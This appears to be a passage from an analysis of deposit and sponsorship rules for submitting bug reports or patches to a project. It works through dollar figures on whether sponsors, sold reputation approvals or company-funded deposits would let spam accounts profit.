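A sponsor who posts the deposit in cash doesn't create this loophole, because somebody still loses $100 when the report fails. An operator therefore gains nothing by sponsoring their own second account. But a sponsor who receives a tenth of the reward breaks even only if the report has a 50% chance of being real, compared with 9.2% for people who post their own deposit. The sponsor also has to read the report first, so the newcomer still needs an expert's time.

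Sponsors who risk only reputation can sell their approval. A member who values the locked reputation at $500 and sees a 20% chance of losing it may accept slightly more than $100 to vouch for a stranger. An operator who buys that approval for a new account and sends 50 reports from it pays about $2 per report, less than the $9 average gain from a report with a 1% chance of success. Limiting the new account to 11 reports would make the purchase unprofitable, and few honest newcomers would need more.

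Volunteers are harder to sponsor because they have no reward to share. A company that relies on the project could still post deposits for them. On 100 patches a year, each with a 90% chance of passing, the company would lose about $1,000 a year.
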